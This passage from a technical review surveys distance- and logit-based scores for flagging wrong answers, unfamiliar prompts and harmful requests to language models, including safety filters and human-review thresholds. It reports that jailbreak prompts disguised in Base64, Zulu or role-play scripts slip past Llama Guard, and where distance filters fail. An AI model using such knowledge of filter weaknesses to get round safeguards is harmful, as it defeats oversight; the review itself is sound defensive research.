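A low average marks the answer as probably wrong. An answer consisting of the settled vector followed by the unsettled one would have an NCI of 1.72 and an fDBD of 0.27.

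### Replacing the average feature vector

The image versions of these detectors compute $\mu$ from the training data. The training data of a large language model are often secret and always enormous, so Liu and colleagues look for a substitute in the output layer itself. They use the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible, reasoning that the average feature vector should lie near the point of greatest uncertainty. With a matrix $W$ of token vectors, a vector $b$ of biases and a matrix $P$ that subtracts the mean over all tokens, this point is

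$$\hat z = -(W^{\top} P W)^{\dagger}\, W^{\top} P\, b$$

where $\dagger$ marks a generalized inverse. If there are no biases, every logit is zero at the origin and the formula gives $\hat z = 0$.

The team compared this substitute with a measured average on CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model with no output biases, which wrote out its reasoning before each answer. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The simplest baseline is perplexity, computed this time from the probabilities of the tokens in the model's own answer.

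| Score | AUROC on CSQA, % |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2 |
| NCI, average measured on CSQA training questions | 62.8 |
| NCI, average set to zero | 66.1 |
| fDBD, all rival tokens | 68.2 |
| fDBD, top 1,000 rivals | 69.2 |

Using the measured average as the center worked worse than using zero, and slightly worse than perplexity did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of a language model's training data, which makes the average of any small sample biased. CSQA questions all have the same format and similar subjects, so their average represents CSQA better than it represents the training data as a whole.

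The two-token example suggests how subtracting such an average can do harm. The settled and unsettled vectors, (3, 1) and (3, 2.5), have an average of (3, 1.75), so after subtraction they become (0, −0.75) and (0, 0.75). This removes the component they shared, which lay along the vector for "Paris". Both are now at right angles to that vector and get an NCI of 0. In the real experiment, the loss was only about three points. The result shows that the origin was a more useful reference point, but not that it is close to the true average.

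### Results on other models and tasks

The next table shows AUROC in percent for three models on CSQA and two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and AQuA. The "best baseline" is the highest figure among ten existing methods, including perplexity, except for the largest model, where it is the highest among three. Some of the ten generate several answers and check whether they agree.

| Model and questions | Perplexity | Best baseline | NCI | fDBD |
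|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 63.2 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 72.9 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 61.9 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 71.5 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 71.7 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-3-32B, CSQA | 58.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen-3-32B, GSM8K | 76.9 | 76.9 | 75.8 | 80.6 |
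| Qwen-3-32B, AQuA | 53.9 | 58.2 | 60.3 | 65.4 |

fDBD did better than every baseline in all nine tests, by between 1 and 7 points. NCI fell short of the best baseline twice, both times on GSM8K. The AQuA set has only 254 questions, so differences of a few points there could be chance, but the overall pattern is consistent. fDBD also beat perplexity on a model from another company, Mistral-7B, by 66.4% to 59.0% on CSQA.

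Computing the scores added about 2% to the time Llama needed to generate each token. The scores also worked when the model picked tokens partly at random, as chatbots often do. Across four levels of randomness, fDBD averaged between 68.2% and 69.3% on CSQA, compared with 62.1% to 63.5% for perplexity.

They are still weak detectors. An AUROC of 69.2% means that in about three of every ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer looks more certain. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Its answers often have only a few tokens, which leaves fewer steps to average.

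Averaging over a long answer may also hide a single doubtful token, such as the dose of a drug, even if the whole answer depends on it. Many of the other tokens give the detector almost no information. For example, the team told the model to end each CSQA response with the phrase "So the answer is", followed by a letter. The tokens of that phrase are presumably predictable whether the letter is right or wrong. The same is true of routine words throughout an answer.

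### Wrong answers and unfamiliar questions

Liu and colleagues see error detection and OOD detection as versions of one problem because both require measuring a model's uncertainty. An image classifier that has to label an airplane "cat" or "dog" produces something like a hallucination, a fluent answer with no basis. This comparison explains why they tried these detectors, but uncertainty is not the same as unfamiliarity. Paplhám and colleagues showed that finding unfamiliar inputs and withholding wrong answers require different scores.

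All the tests compare right answers with wrong ones. The study counts any incorrect response as a hallucination, including an arithmetic slip in an ordinary school problem. One GSM8K problem is to calculate how much a woman earns by selling the eggs left after breakfast and baking. If a model subtracts wrongly, it has made a mistake on familiar material, so a detector that catches the mistake has not detected unfamiliar material.

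The results for different numbers of rivals suggest that the scores mostly measure how strongly the model prefers its top token to the alternatives. On CSQA, fDBD reached 68.6% with only the strongest rival, slightly more than with the whole vocabulary and close to the best figure of 69.2%. Nearly all the useful information was therefore in the gap between the top two tokens. That gap is small when a familiar story opening has two likely continuations, and it can be large for a sentence about an invented drug.

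The scores also detect some errors other than mistakes in reasoning. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, which a model might be expected to repeat with confidence. With another language model judging the answers, NCI reached an AUROC of 68.2% and fDBD 67.8% on Llama, compared with 63.8% for perplexity. The scores evidently tend to indicate somewhat less confidence when a model repeats a misconception than when it states a fact. But the misconceptions are common in ordinary text, so this too is evidence about wrong answers to familiar questions.

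Error detection is useful because, for many purposes, an overseer would rather know that an answer is wrong than that its subject is unusual. But it doesn't count as detecting unfamiliarity. To test whether a score detects unfamiliarity, researchers would need right and wrong answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions. If NCI or fDBD could separate unfamiliar questions from familiar ones among the correct answers alone, the scores would contain information about familiarity that errors can't explain. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't include such a comparison.

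The test would also have to control for length. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) examines a distance score based on how a language model's internal representations change from layer to layer. On one dataset, the score separated spam from normal text with an AUROC of 91.9%, but this fell to 53.0% when the messages compared were of similar length, so most of the apparent detection came from length. Averaging NCI or fDBD over the steps of an answer doesn't rule out the same problem, because long answers may contain a larger share of routine tokens than short ones.

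## Can distance from reference examples flag prompts a generative model should not handle alone?

The centers at a language model's output belong to tokens, so distance to them can't measure whether a whole request is unusual. A developer can instead collect prompts that the system is supposed to handle, or answers that people have accepted, and measure how far each new prompt or answer lies from that collection.

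### One vector for a whole text

A language model produces a feature vector for every token, so a prompt of 40 tokens gives 40 vectors. The developer first has to pool them into one, usually by averaging:

$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the feature vector of token $i$ at some chosen layer and $L$ is the number of tokens. Another option is to keep only the last token's vector. In a model that reads from left to right, this is the only vector that can depend on the entire prompt.

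The rest works as it does for images, with the Mahalanobis distance computed from the pooled vectors of the reference prompts. If these prompts have no classes, a single center is enough.

A general language model's own training data are rarely a practical reference. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analyzing language models, points out that the data are often inaccessible or too large to explore. *AP-OOD* adds that they are so broad that it is hard to find texts clearly outside them. It also notes that models go through several stages of training, so it isn't obvious which stage should define what counts as familiar. Researchers therefore choose a narrower reference, such as the texts for one task.

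The choice of reference examples changes what an alarm means. Suppose a toll-road company runs an assistant on a general model and uses past questions about tolls and invoices as its reference. A question about a Shakespeare sonnet would be far from those examples, although the model could probably answer it well. The model's training data wouldn't include a toll discount that began last week, yet a question about it would be close to the reference. The distance measures how much a question differs from the assistant's usual work, which may have little to do with whether the model can answer it.

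### Summaries and translations

When a model has one narrow task, the reference examples and the training data can be the same. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on BBC articles with short summaries. When they gave it CNN articles, a common failure was a summary that read "All images are copyrighted."

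The model has an encoder, which reads the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. The team averaged the token vectors from each and fitted one Gaussian to the BBC articles and another to their human-written summaries. They also adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren had introduced for classifiers the year before. For articles, they subtracted the distance to the center of a broad collection of web pages, so a negative score means that an article is more like the BBC's than like the web in general. For summaries, they subtracted the distance to the center of the model's own summaries of web pages.

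The table gives AUROC in percent for separating BBC material from four other collections. Perplexity again refers to the model's own output.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Article, Mahalanobis | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Article, relative | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Summary, Mahalanobis | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
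| Summary, relative | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing at flagging CNN and Daily Mail articles, so the model was typically more confident about them than about the BBC articles it had trained on. On the two news collections, distances between summaries worked better than distances between articles. Ren and colleagues suggest that a bad summary, such as the copyright notice, looks very different from a human-written one.

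They ran the same tests on an English-French translation model, where every score failed to identify legal texts as unfamiliar. The relative distance between inputs had an AUROC of 38.9%. The legal texts may have looked familiar because 48.8% of their distinct words also appeared in the training data. But the model translated them well, and better than the other unfamiliar collections, so an overseer who wanted to catch bad translations would have lost little by letting them through.

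Abstaining on everything unfamiliar would discard many good outputs, so the team also tried to predict quality directly. People rated 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources, on a scale of one to five. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well a score agrees with these ratings. It is roughly the share of summary pairs that the score and the raters rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 0 means no relation.

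Among BBC summaries, perplexity had a $\tau$ of 0.256 and the relative distance between summaries only 0.053. Across all four sources combined, distance had a $\tau$ of 0.385 and perplexity 0.300. Distance therefore predicted quality mainly by identifying sources on which the model did badly, and was almost no help in identifying which BBC summaries were poor. Perplexity was weak on a different source, with a $\tau$ of only 0.068 within the chat dialogues.

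Adding each summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance gave a $\tau$ of 0.415. A summary with higher perplexity than 60% of the others and a greater distance than 90% of them would score 150. The system withholds the summaries with the highest totals, which the team calls selective generation. It withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chats first, and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN summaries until it was withholding more than 30% of all summaries.

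Combining distance with perplexity helped less for translation, raising $\tau$ from 0.286 for perplexity alone to 0.361. Distance alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of the translations, which few services could do.

### Changed domains and new classes

Ren's team used a model already trained for its task. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested whether a pretrained encoder could detect unfamiliar text without such training. They used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to measure distances from newsgroup posts, with seven other collections, including film reviews and image captions, as unfamiliar text. With the Mahalanobis distance, they missed only 1.2% of the film reviews and nothing in the other six collections. With the best fine-tuned version, they missed 24.8% of one of those six.

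The same encoder did little better than chance when the unfamiliar texts were new categories from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news items by category and used some categories as the reference. The pretrained encoder missed 93.9% of items from the other categories, with an AUROC of 55.0%. After fine-tuning on the reference categories, it missed 46.7%.

Their explanation is that pretraining puts each kind of text in its own cluster, so a film review is far from any newsgroup post, but news items of every category share one cluster. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into separate classes, which helps detect new categories but opens gaps between the classes where other kinds of text can land.

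Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off across eight pairs of datasets and concluded that no existing method did well on both kinds of change (*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*). The table shows AUROC in percent for Mahalanobis distances.

| Features | Same classes, different source | New classes, same source |
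|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 93.3 | 74.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Fine-tuned with an extra loss that separates classes | 85.5 | 87.5 |

The third row is a fair compromise, though it still missed 51.7% of the texts from a different source. The team's own method, GNOME, uses both encoders. It rescales the pretrained and fine-tuned distances, using their mean and standard deviation on familiar texts, and averages them. This lowered the average miss rate by about eight points compared with the best earlier method. The pretrained image model DINOv2 showed a similar trade-off on single-domain images, so the trade-off doesn't seem specific to text.

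Some of the success on changed sources may be less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues note that reviews average 230 tokens in IMDB and 19 in SST-2, two of the film collections. Counting words would be enough to separate them. As fine-tuning went on, sentence length became harder to recover from the features and detection got worse, so the pretrained distance may have depended partly on length.

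### Larger models and cosine distance

The gap is smaller in larger models. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token's vector. Without fine-tuning, models of every size detected texts from other datasets almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 99% or more.

The near-OOD test used customer requests about banking or travel, with half the request types in each domain held out. With cosine distance, the smallest model missed 58.7% of new banking requests and 73.8% of new travel requests, while the largest missed 20.0% and 7.6%. Improvement with size wasn't steady, since the 13-billion-parameter model was hardly better than the smallest on travel.

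Liu and colleagues recommend cosine distance and explain its success geometrically. Features from BERT and its relatives lie in a narrow cone, so the angle between any two texts is small. LLaMA's features spread out in many directions, which makes angles more informative. But the case for cosine distance is weaker than the recommendation suggests, because before fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance was within about two AUROC points of it in every test and sometimes ahead.

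The clearest difference came when they fine-tuned on a single film review per class. Cosine distance still had an AUROC of 95.4%, while Mahalanobis distance fell to exactly 50%. This is probably because each example was its own class average, so all the differences from the averages were zero and there was no spread to measure. A developer who starts with a handful of accepted prompts would do better with cosine distance.

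### When averaging destroys the signal

Averaging tokens can erase what makes a text unusual. If one token in a hundred is strange, the average moves by only a hundredth of that token's displacement. *AP-OOD* includes a toy example with two-token texts. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

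The method replaces the plain average with a weighted one, known as attention pooling:

$$\bar z = \sum_i a_i z_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_j}}$$

Tokens that point in the direction of the learned vector $w$ get more weight, and $\beta$ controls how much more. The method pools all the reference tokens in the same way to get a center $\mu$. It scores a text by $(w \cdot \bar z - w \cdot \mu)^2$, summed over several learned vectors.

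In the toy case, let $w$ be (1, 1) and $\beta$ be 1. For a familiar text, $w \cdot z_i$ is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02. The pooled vector is then about (0.96, 0.96), and $w \cdot \bar z = 1.93$. For an unfamiliar text, both products are 0, so the weights are equal and $w \cdot \bar z$ is 0. The reference tokens have the same mixture as a familiar text, so $w \cdot \mu$ is also 1.93. The familiar text scores 0 and the unfamiliar one about 3.7.

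The vectors can be learned from familiar texts alone. Training keeps those texts close to the center, and an extra term stops $w$ from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. If $\beta$ is 0, all tokens count equally. If there are also as many learned vectors as dimensions, the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

On the BBC summarization task, AP-OOD's average FPR95 for articles was 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method and 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance with plain averaging. The improvement was largest on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where plain averaging missed 92.2% of them, the best earlier method 74.2%, and AP-OOD 12.9%. Averaging evidently lost a lot of the information in the individual tokens.

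Detection improved much less in translation. The best baseline, perplexity, had an average FPR95 of 77.1%, and AP-OOD lowered this only to 70.4%. The team argues that perplexity is more useful in translation than in summarization because the source sentence leaves few acceptable choices. An article has many good summaries, so aleatoric uncertainty can raise a summarizer's perplexity even on familiar articles.

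The translation baselines also vary a lot between studies. For texts about information technology, perplexity had an AUROC of 34.3% in Ren's experiments and 91.3% in these. Both teams trained the same type of translation model on the same corpus, though for different lengths of time. A developer can't assume that a score will match its published result, even on a very similar model.

### Distance as a safety filter

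The same idea can work as a safety filter if the reference examples are harmless prompts. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, argue that filters trained on known attacks will always lag behind new ones, so it is better to learn what ordinary, harmless use looks like and flag everything else. Their system, T3, uses about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections and no harmful ones.

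T3 turns each prompt into vectors with three text encoders. For each encoder, it draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's $k$th nearest neighbor among the references. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its $k$th nearest neighbor among the other test prompts, and records whether any references fall inside and what share. These four measurements per encoder give twelve numbers for each prompt. A simple statistical model, fitted only to harmless prompts, checks whether they look normal.

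Half of these numbers depend on which other prompts are in the same test, so the same prompt can score differently in a different test. This matters in use because a live system receives prompts one at a time or in mixed batches that may be very different from a benchmark.

The table shows results for one of T3's two versions. FPR95 is the share of harmless prompts that a filter flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. The last column gives the lowest figure among the dedicated safety filters compared.

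| Benchmark | T3, AUROC (%) | T3, FPR95 (%) | Best other filter, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 99.4 | 2.0 | 51.7 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 99.1 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 96.8 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8 | 17.3 | 66.5 |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8 | 87.6 | 72.7 |
| XSTest (short, plainly worded questions) | 58.0 | 87.6 | 73.8 |

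Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold reduction, but that figure compares T3 with DuoGuard, a filter with an FPR95 of 75.2%. Against Perspective API, a commercial filter, the reduction is about 26-fold, and Perspective did slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments.

The last two rows are more troubling. A short, polite question about how to hurt someone can use ordinary language, and T3 seems to have little signal to detect when a prompt's meaning is harmful but its style is not unusual. On OR-Bench, which tests whether filters refuse harmless requests that look risky, T3's FPR95 was 25.2%, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter.

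The strong results may also be flawed because, in each test, the harmful texts came from the benchmark and the harmless ones from T3's own collections of instructions. An offensive social media post differs from an instruction to an assistant in many ways besides being offensive, so T3 may have been telling posts from instructions rather than harmful text from harmless text. The results in other languages raise a similar doubt. T3 learned from English prompts only, and had AUROCs of about 98% on toxic prompts in all 14 languages of one benchmark. It may recognize toxicity in Japanese, for example, or it may flag any Japanese text, and testing it on harmless Japanese prompts would show which.

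T3 takes little data or compute to run. Its AUROC was around 90% with just 1,000 reference prompts. Checking a model's output every 20 tokens slowed generation by 1.5% on a job of 500 prompts and 6% on one of 5,000.

### Unusual requests to a trained filter

*AdaptiveGuard* uses distance for a narrower purpose, to detect kinds of attack that a safety filter hasn't learned to catch. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built it with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer assistant runs on a language model. They were responding to a weakness in the safety filter Llama Guard, which caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts in their test but only 12% of the same prompts in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

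AdaptiveGuard is a small GPT-2 that labels prompts safe or unsafe. It averages the token vectors from its second-to-last layer and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to two centers, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe ones. A prompt far from both is unfamiliar. This separates familiarity from safety. For example, a plainly worded request for a bomb recipe should land near the unsafe center, so the classifier blocks it without having to flag it as unfamiliar.

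The team set the threshold at the distance that 99% of the training prompts fell within. They tested it on 1,050 unsafe prompts disguised in ten ways, including Base64, Zulu and role-playing scripts, mixed with 954 ordinary prompts. AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. By these figures, it wrongly flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. Only 1% of the training prompts fell beyond the threshold, so the new ordinary prompts lay somewhat farther out than those in training.

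Two features of the design make the task easier than detecting a completely new attack. Training used 17,176 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) as examples of unfamiliar input. The ordinary training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, while role-playing scripts tend to be much longer. Yang and colleagues don't report results for prompts of similar length, so we can't tell how much of the detection came from length alone.

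AdaptiveGuard treats each prompt it flags as unsafe and trains on it. It typically needed two such updates to reach its best result on a new type of attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. But the update experiment used only real attacks. In live use, AdaptiveGuard would also train on harmless prompts flagged by mistake, and it could learn to block customers' harmless prompts unless someone checked the flags first.

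### Matching texts by length

The spam detector mentioned earlier, which mostly measured length, comes from *Useful Features, Backward Scores* by Hamidreza Saghir. The study compares several scores on four tasks. Each task uses ordinary text as the reference and treats toxic chats, jailbreaks, hateful tweets or spam as unfamiliar. Both groups in a task come from the same collection, although the jailbreak collection drew its harmful and harmless prompts from different places.

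To control for length, Saghir sorted the texts into bins by token count and drew equal numbers of ordinary and unfamiliar texts from each bin. The table shows AUROC in percent before and after this matching for two scores computed with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The first adapts D²HScore, a detector that uses the scatter of token vectors and their drift between layers. The second, Saghir's own, is a Mahalanobis distance on nine features that describe how a text's representation changes from layer to layer.

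| Unfamiliar texts | Adapted D²HScore | Distance on nine layer features |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chats | 67.8 → 50.4 | 41.9 → 42.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 83.6 → 45.5 | 76.5 → 85.0 |
| Hateful tweets | 55.1 → 51.4 | 37.9 → 39.5 |
| Spam | 91.9 → 53.0 | 82.8 → 84.8 |

Before matching, the spam messages were on average more than twice as long as the ordinary ones, and the jailbreaks more than three times as long. The second score was still successful on both after matching. However, only 30% of the messages in the spam task had counterparts of similar length, so the matched figures for that task describe only those messages.

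### Why distance can rank texts backward

The problem was different for the toxic chats and hateful tweets. Harmful text usually looked more ordinary than harmless text on the second score, so an overseer who reviewed the most distant texts first would have found harmful ones more slowly than by choosing at random.

The features themselves contained useful information. On a fresh set of tweets, matched for length, a linear classifier trained on labeled examples with the same nine features reached an AUROC of 64.4%, while the distance reached 44.4%. On toxic chats, the classifier reached 65.6% and the distance reached 45.7%.

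The explanation lies in what a distance averages. Let $\mu$ be the reference center, and take any group of texts with feature vectors $Z$ and its own center $\nu$. Write the difference from the reference as a sum of two steps, $Z - \mu = (Z - \nu) + (\nu - \mu)$, and expand the square:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Z-\mu\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert Z-\nu\rVert^2 + 2(\nu-\mu)\cdot\mathbb{E}[Z-\nu] + \lVert \nu-\mu\rVert^2$$

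The middle term is zero, because the differences from a group's own average cancel out. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Z-\mu\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert \nu-\mu\rVert^2}_{\text{displacement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert Z-\nu\rVert^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

A group's mean squared distance from a reference point equals the squared distance from that point to the group's center plus the members' mean squared distance from the center. The same is true of squared Mahalanobis distance when both terms use that metric.

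Now suppose the ordinary texts are centered on the reference with a spread of 9, and the harmful ones are centered one unit away with a spread of 4. The mean squared distance from the reference is 0 + 9 = 9 for the ordinary texts and 1 + 4 = 5 for the harmful ones. The harmful texts are closer on average, even though their center is farther away, because they are less spread out.

If both groups follow Gaussians on a line, with standard deviations of 3 and 2, the AUROC of the distance is about 41%. A score that ranked the points by their position along the line, increasing toward the harmful group, would reach about 61%. This resembles the pattern in the hateful tweets. Distance treats both directions alike, so it misses information that a classifier trained on labeled examples can learn to use.

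The table shows the split for the fresh test sets. Each figure in the middle columns is the unfamiliar group's value minus the ordinary group's.

| Unfamiliar texts | Displacement | Spread | Total | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chats | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 45.7 |
| Hateful tweets | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 | 44.4 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 65.7 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 74.2 |

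In all four tasks, the unfamiliar center was farther from the reference than the ordinary center. The shift was small for the toxic and hateful texts, which were much more alike than ordinary texts. Saghir doesn't identify why they are so similar.

Means don't fully determine AUROC, so Saghir also moved each unfamiliar point toward or away from its group's center until both groups had equal spread. This raised AUROC from 44.4% to 54.5% for hateful tweets and from 45.7% to 57.2% for toxic chats, but lowered it from 74.2% to 63.6% for spam, where the wide scatter had been helping. The adjustment is useful only for diagnosis, since it requires knowing which texts are harmful. Reversing the score would turn the 44.4% for hateful tweets into 55.6%, but it would also reverse the good result on spam, and a developer with only ordinary texts can't tell which case applies.

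### Where the reversal appeared and where it didn't

The backward ranking appeared again, weakly, on two new collections. For toxic comments from Civil Comments, AUROC was 47.8% in a first test, which was too close to chance to be conclusive, and 46.7% in a larger one (95% interval 44.8% to 48.7%). For ironic tweets against sincere ones, it was 43.5%. Four other small models gave similar results on the original tasks, except that one ranked toxic chats at chance rather than below it. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

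It didn't appear in ten other datasets that Saghir had processed earlier. Five gave AUROCs above chance, including 79.2% for unfamiliar topics in DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, 71.1% for prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model) and 68.7% for sports stories among world news. The other five were inconclusive. The 65.7% for jailbreaks is also uncertain, because only 18 prompts of each kind remained after matching.

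A more conventional score did better when the topic changed. Saghir averaged the last layer's token vectors and measured the cosine distance to the ten nearest reference texts. This gave 90.4% for sports stories among world news and 89.1% for spam, but only 57.3% for new types of banking request. For toxic chats it gave 30.2%, a worse reversal than the original score's, so averaging over tokens doesn't prevent the reversal.

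These results strengthen the doubt about T3. T3 had an AUROC of 96.8% on Civil Comments when the harmless texts were instructions to an assistant. Saghir's distance had an AUROC of 46.7% when the harmless texts were other comments from the same collection. The two systems use different features, so the choice of harmless texts can't explain the whole gap. But a company that moderates comments would face Saghir's version of the task, in which harmful and harmless texts come from the same people on the same site.

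## What happens when a distance score decides which cases a person reviews?

An operator who uses a distance score has to choose a threshold and have people review every input that scores above it. AUROC and FPR95 don't determine how much work this creates, because they don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the inputs people review are familiar ones, even if the detector is good.

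### Base rates and workload

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 99,000 familiar inputs will falsely flag the other 4,950.

If the detector's FPR95 is 60%, it catches 400 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, and only 7.5% of the 5,350 alerts reviewers get are correct. If FPR95 is 10%, it catches 900, and 15.4% of the 5,850 alerts are correct. Image detectors have had an FPR95 below 10% on some far OOD collections and above 60% on many near OOD ones.

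In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $a$ of the familiar ones, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

If one input in a thousand were unfamiliar, instead of one in a hundred, only 2% of the alerts at this threshold would be for unfamiliar inputs, even if the detector caught all of them.

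Reviewing 5,350 alerts at one minute each takes 89 hours, which is an eight-hour day for about eleven people. Screening doesn't make the accepted inputs much safer. With an FPR95 of 60%, 600 of the 94,650 accepted inputs are unfamiliar, which is 0.63%, compared with 1% before screening.

FPR95 describes only one threshold, so we calculate the table's values at other thresholds by assuming that familiar and unfamiliar scores both follow Gaussians with the same spread. The percentages in brackets are the shares of alerts that are real.

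| Familiar inputs accepted | False alerts | Caught, FPR95 of 60% | Caught, FPR95 of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,900 | 544 (5.2%) | 950 (8.8%) |
| 95% | 4,950 | 400 (7.5%) | 900 (15.4%) |
| 99% | 990 | 175 (15.0%) | 726 (42.3%) |
| 99.9% | 99 | 45 (31%) | 435 (81%) |

Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% removes 3,960 false alerts, but the better detector misses 174 more unfamiliar inputs. The change is therefore worthwhile only if missing one unfamiliar input does less harm than about 23 wasted reviews. For the weaker detector, the break-even point is about 18 reviews. A moderation team might accept that trade more readily than a hospital would.

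### Calibrating the threshold on familiar data

Conformal p-values make precise what a threshold chosen on familiar inputs can guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied them for detecting outliers. The operator scores $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set. A new input with score $s$ then gets

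$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where $s_i$ are the calibration scores and $\#$ counts how many are at least as high as $s$. If 39 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 40/1,000, or 0.04. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), which applies the method to the spectra of short-lived events in the sky, reads such a value as meaning that only 4% of familiar spectra in the predicted class look at least this anomalous.

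The operator flags every input with $p \le 0.05$. A familiar input that arises in the same way as the calibration inputs is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so its chance of landing in the top 50 is 5%. This symmetry between old and new inputs is called exchangeability. The result holds whatever the distribution of the scores, so it applies to distances, energies or any other score.

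A small p-value requires enough calibration inputs. If the five familiar photographs in the earlier ten-score example are the calibration inputs, the airplane's score of 5.0 is higher than all of theirs, yet its p-value is 1/6. A p-value of 0.05 or less requires at least 19 calibration inputs, and with exactly 19, the threshold is the highest calibration score.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Across sets of 999 inputs, the actual false alarm rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. With 99 inputs, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a method for lowering the cutoff so that the rate stays under a target with a chosen probability. To be 90% sure of staying under 5% with 999 calibration inputs, an operator would flag inputs with $p$ at or below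 about 0.041.

Bates and colleagues also proved that conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. This is closer to what a reviewer cares about, but controlling it can't make a poor score detect more cases. In the table, fewer than one in five alerts are false for the better detector at the 99.9% threshold, but no threshold shown achieves this for the weaker one.

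These guarantees don't cover what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector catches. A random number generator would satisfy the 5% bound but catch only 50 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) likewise notes that weak scores can give valid p-values but few true discoveries. If feature collapse puts an airplane next to the dog center, the airplane will get a high but valid p-value.

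The bound on false alarms also fails when the familiar data change. Suppose a new camera raises every familiar score by half a standard deviation. Under the Gaussian assumption, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%, and reviewers get about 12,500 false alarms a day instead of 4,950. They could not tell from the p-values that the camera was the cause.

Unfamiliar inputs in the calibration set cause the opposite problem. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they usually raise the p-values of new inputs, which lowers the false alarm rate but lets more outliers through. An operator who aimed to flag 1% of familiar inputs but calibrated on the raw daily stream, 1% of which is unfamiliar, would flag only about 0.4% of familiar inputs. The better detector would then catch about 607 unfamiliar inputs instead of 726.

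### Rejecting likely errors instead

Selective prediction aims to withhold likely errors rather than flag unfamiliar inputs. A system answers when a score is low enough and otherwise passes the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes, and a lower curve is better.

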